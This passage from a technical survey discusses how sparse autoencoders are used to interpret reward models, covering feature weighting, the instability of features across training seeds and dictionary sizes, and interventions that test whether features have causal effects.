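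e ≈ b + Σ zᵢdᵢ

where b is a fixed vector. Training adjusts both halves to make the rebuilt embedding as accurate as possible. Taking the dot product with the reward direction gives

r ≈ v · b + Σ zᵢ(v · dᵢ)

This is again a weighted sum, in which the activation zᵢ is a feature and v · dᵢ is its weight. An auditor lists the features with the largest weights and names each one after reading the replies that activate it most strongly. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a pretrained autoencoder into the reward model itself.

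Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, rank features by how differently they respond to preferred and rejected replies instead. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the activations of reward models for safety. For each feature, they added up its activations over all preferred replies, h⁺, and over all rejected ones, h⁻, and computed

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

The constant C stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top features were to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept the 32 with the highest rating. GPT-4o's ratings matched those of human annotators on more than 80% of a random sample of 500 features. The agreement is good evidence that the labels match what people see in the examples, but it doesn't show that another dictionary would contain the same 32 features.

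### Similar scores, different features

Eldagla and colleagues used a dictionary of 16,384 features to compare the population direction with the original reward model's direction. They listed the 50 features with the largest weights in each direction and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index was 0.010 on PRISM, where the lists shared one feature, and 0.020 on Community Alignment, where they shared two. Two random lists of 50 would share 0.15 features on average.

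Yet the two directions often rank replies similarly, as their score correlations of 0.63 and 0.75 showed earlier. The lists mostly repeat what the cosines of 0.01 and 0.05 already showed, and a reader who saw only the lists might conclude that the two reward models value different things.

One reason for the mismatch is that v · dᵢ doesn't account for how much a feature's activation varies. Suppose one feature has weight 0.1 and an activation with standard deviation 10, while another has weight 1 and standard deviation 0.01. The first changes the reward by about 1 from reply to reply and the second by about 0.01, but the second ranks higher on the list. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its feature's activation would correct this. The lists could still differ if features are correlated, because two directions can then produce similar scores from different features.

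The lists can also fail to reflect an important change. Removing the original reward model's component from the population direction lowered accuracy on Community Alignment by 4.2 points, but 43 of the top 50 features stayed the same.

### Would another autoencoder find the same features?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They paired the features of two autoencoders to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in the encoder and the decoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

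By this measure, two autoencoders with 32,768 features trained on a small language model, Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features, and two with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were still easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Being able to name a feature is therefore weak evidence that another training run would find it.

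Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries and more active features. Autoencoders that penalise the absolute size of activations were more stable than TopK ones. Eldagla and colleagues used a TopK autoencoder with 256 active features, trained on 62,984 replies from PRISM. Paulo and Belrose didn't study reward models, but their results are a reason to repeat the comparison of top features with several seeds. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise argues that an autoencoder's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

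The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some added information the smaller autoencoder had missed, while others were finer versions or combinations of features it already had. To study the combinations, they trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary of the first. It split an "Einstein" feature into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany.

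Sparsity favours features that combine concepts. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a dictionary with separate features for colours and shapes uses two active features to describe a blue square, while a larger dictionary with a "blue square" feature uses only one. Similarly, if a reward model gives 1 for politeness and −2 for a refusal, a dictionary could represent a polite refusal with a single feature.

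| Reply | Reward | Active features in a small dictionary | Active feature in a larger one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite answer | 1 | polite | polite answer |
| Polite refusal | −1 | polite, refusal | polite refusal |
| Blunt refusal | −2 | refusal | blunt refusal |

In the small dictionary, "polite" has a weight of 1. The larger dictionary has no "polite" feature, and its "polite refusal" feature has a weight of −1. An auditor who reads only that weight might think that politeness lowers a refusal's reward, although polite refusals get a higher reward than blunt ones.

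More data can't separate features that always occur together. If every polite reply in the data is also formal, the reconstruction is equally good with one feature or two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that separating them reliably takes additional assumptions.

### What can favour one set of features?

Defenders of these methods can reply that an autoencoder is far less arbitrary than an unrestricted basis. Yao and colleagues note that when each activation is penalised separately, the features can only be reordered or change sign, not mixed in other ways. The penalty limits how many features a reply activates, rather than how many a person cares about, so it doesn't require reliable differences between people. But it only helps if training reaches the best solution. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local optima of the training objective,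 and the blue square shows that even the sparsest solution may consist of blends.

An auditor can partly address this problem by training several autoencoders and keeping the features that recur, or by building concept vectors with several writers and keeping the conclusions they agree on. In Paulo and Belrose's tests, features that appeared in more autoencoders were easier to interpret on average. Keeping only recurring features rules out those that depend on a single seed, but it doesn't prove that the remaining features are basic units, since every run might find the same blend.

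A defender may also argue that an auditor has one reward model with one set of coordinates, so its cosines are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this but reply that a more general conclusion requires showing that the cosines stay the same across seeds and training runs.

Interventions can provide stronger evidence, depending on where in the network they are made. Nadaf added multiples of a concept vector c to the embedding and found that the reward rose linearly, with a slope of 1.002 for agreement. But at the final layer the reward is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, so adding αc must change it by α(v · c), where v is the reward direction. The slope is therefore the cosine between v and c multiplied by the length of v. Nadaf's numbers fit this, because dividing each of the six slopes by its cosine gives between 2.8 and 3.0. A random direction would also produce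 a straight line, so this test can't provide evidence for one set of features over another.

Intervening in an earlier layer is more informative because the later layers are non-linear. As the model read a preferred reply, Nadaf also replaced the output of one component at a time with that component's output from the rejected reply. In one example, the component that contributed most to the final reward was in the last layer, but replacing the output of a component in the first layer had the largest effect. Across three examples, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.256 for one reward model and −0.027 for another. The figures are uncertain with so few examples, but they are a reason not to treat a feature's contribution as its causal effect.

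Shi and colleagues used their 32 features to select preference pairs, changed a small share of the training data and trained new reward models. The changes affected safety scores much more than general chat scores, so the features contain information about safety. However, the method ranks pairs by a total over all 32 features, so another dictionary might have selected the same pairs with different features.

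Auditors looking for faults may not need a unique set of features. In the faulty LoRe data, where stray brackets marked the rejected replies, a single feature that responded to brackets would have exposed the problem, whatever the rest of the dictionary contained.
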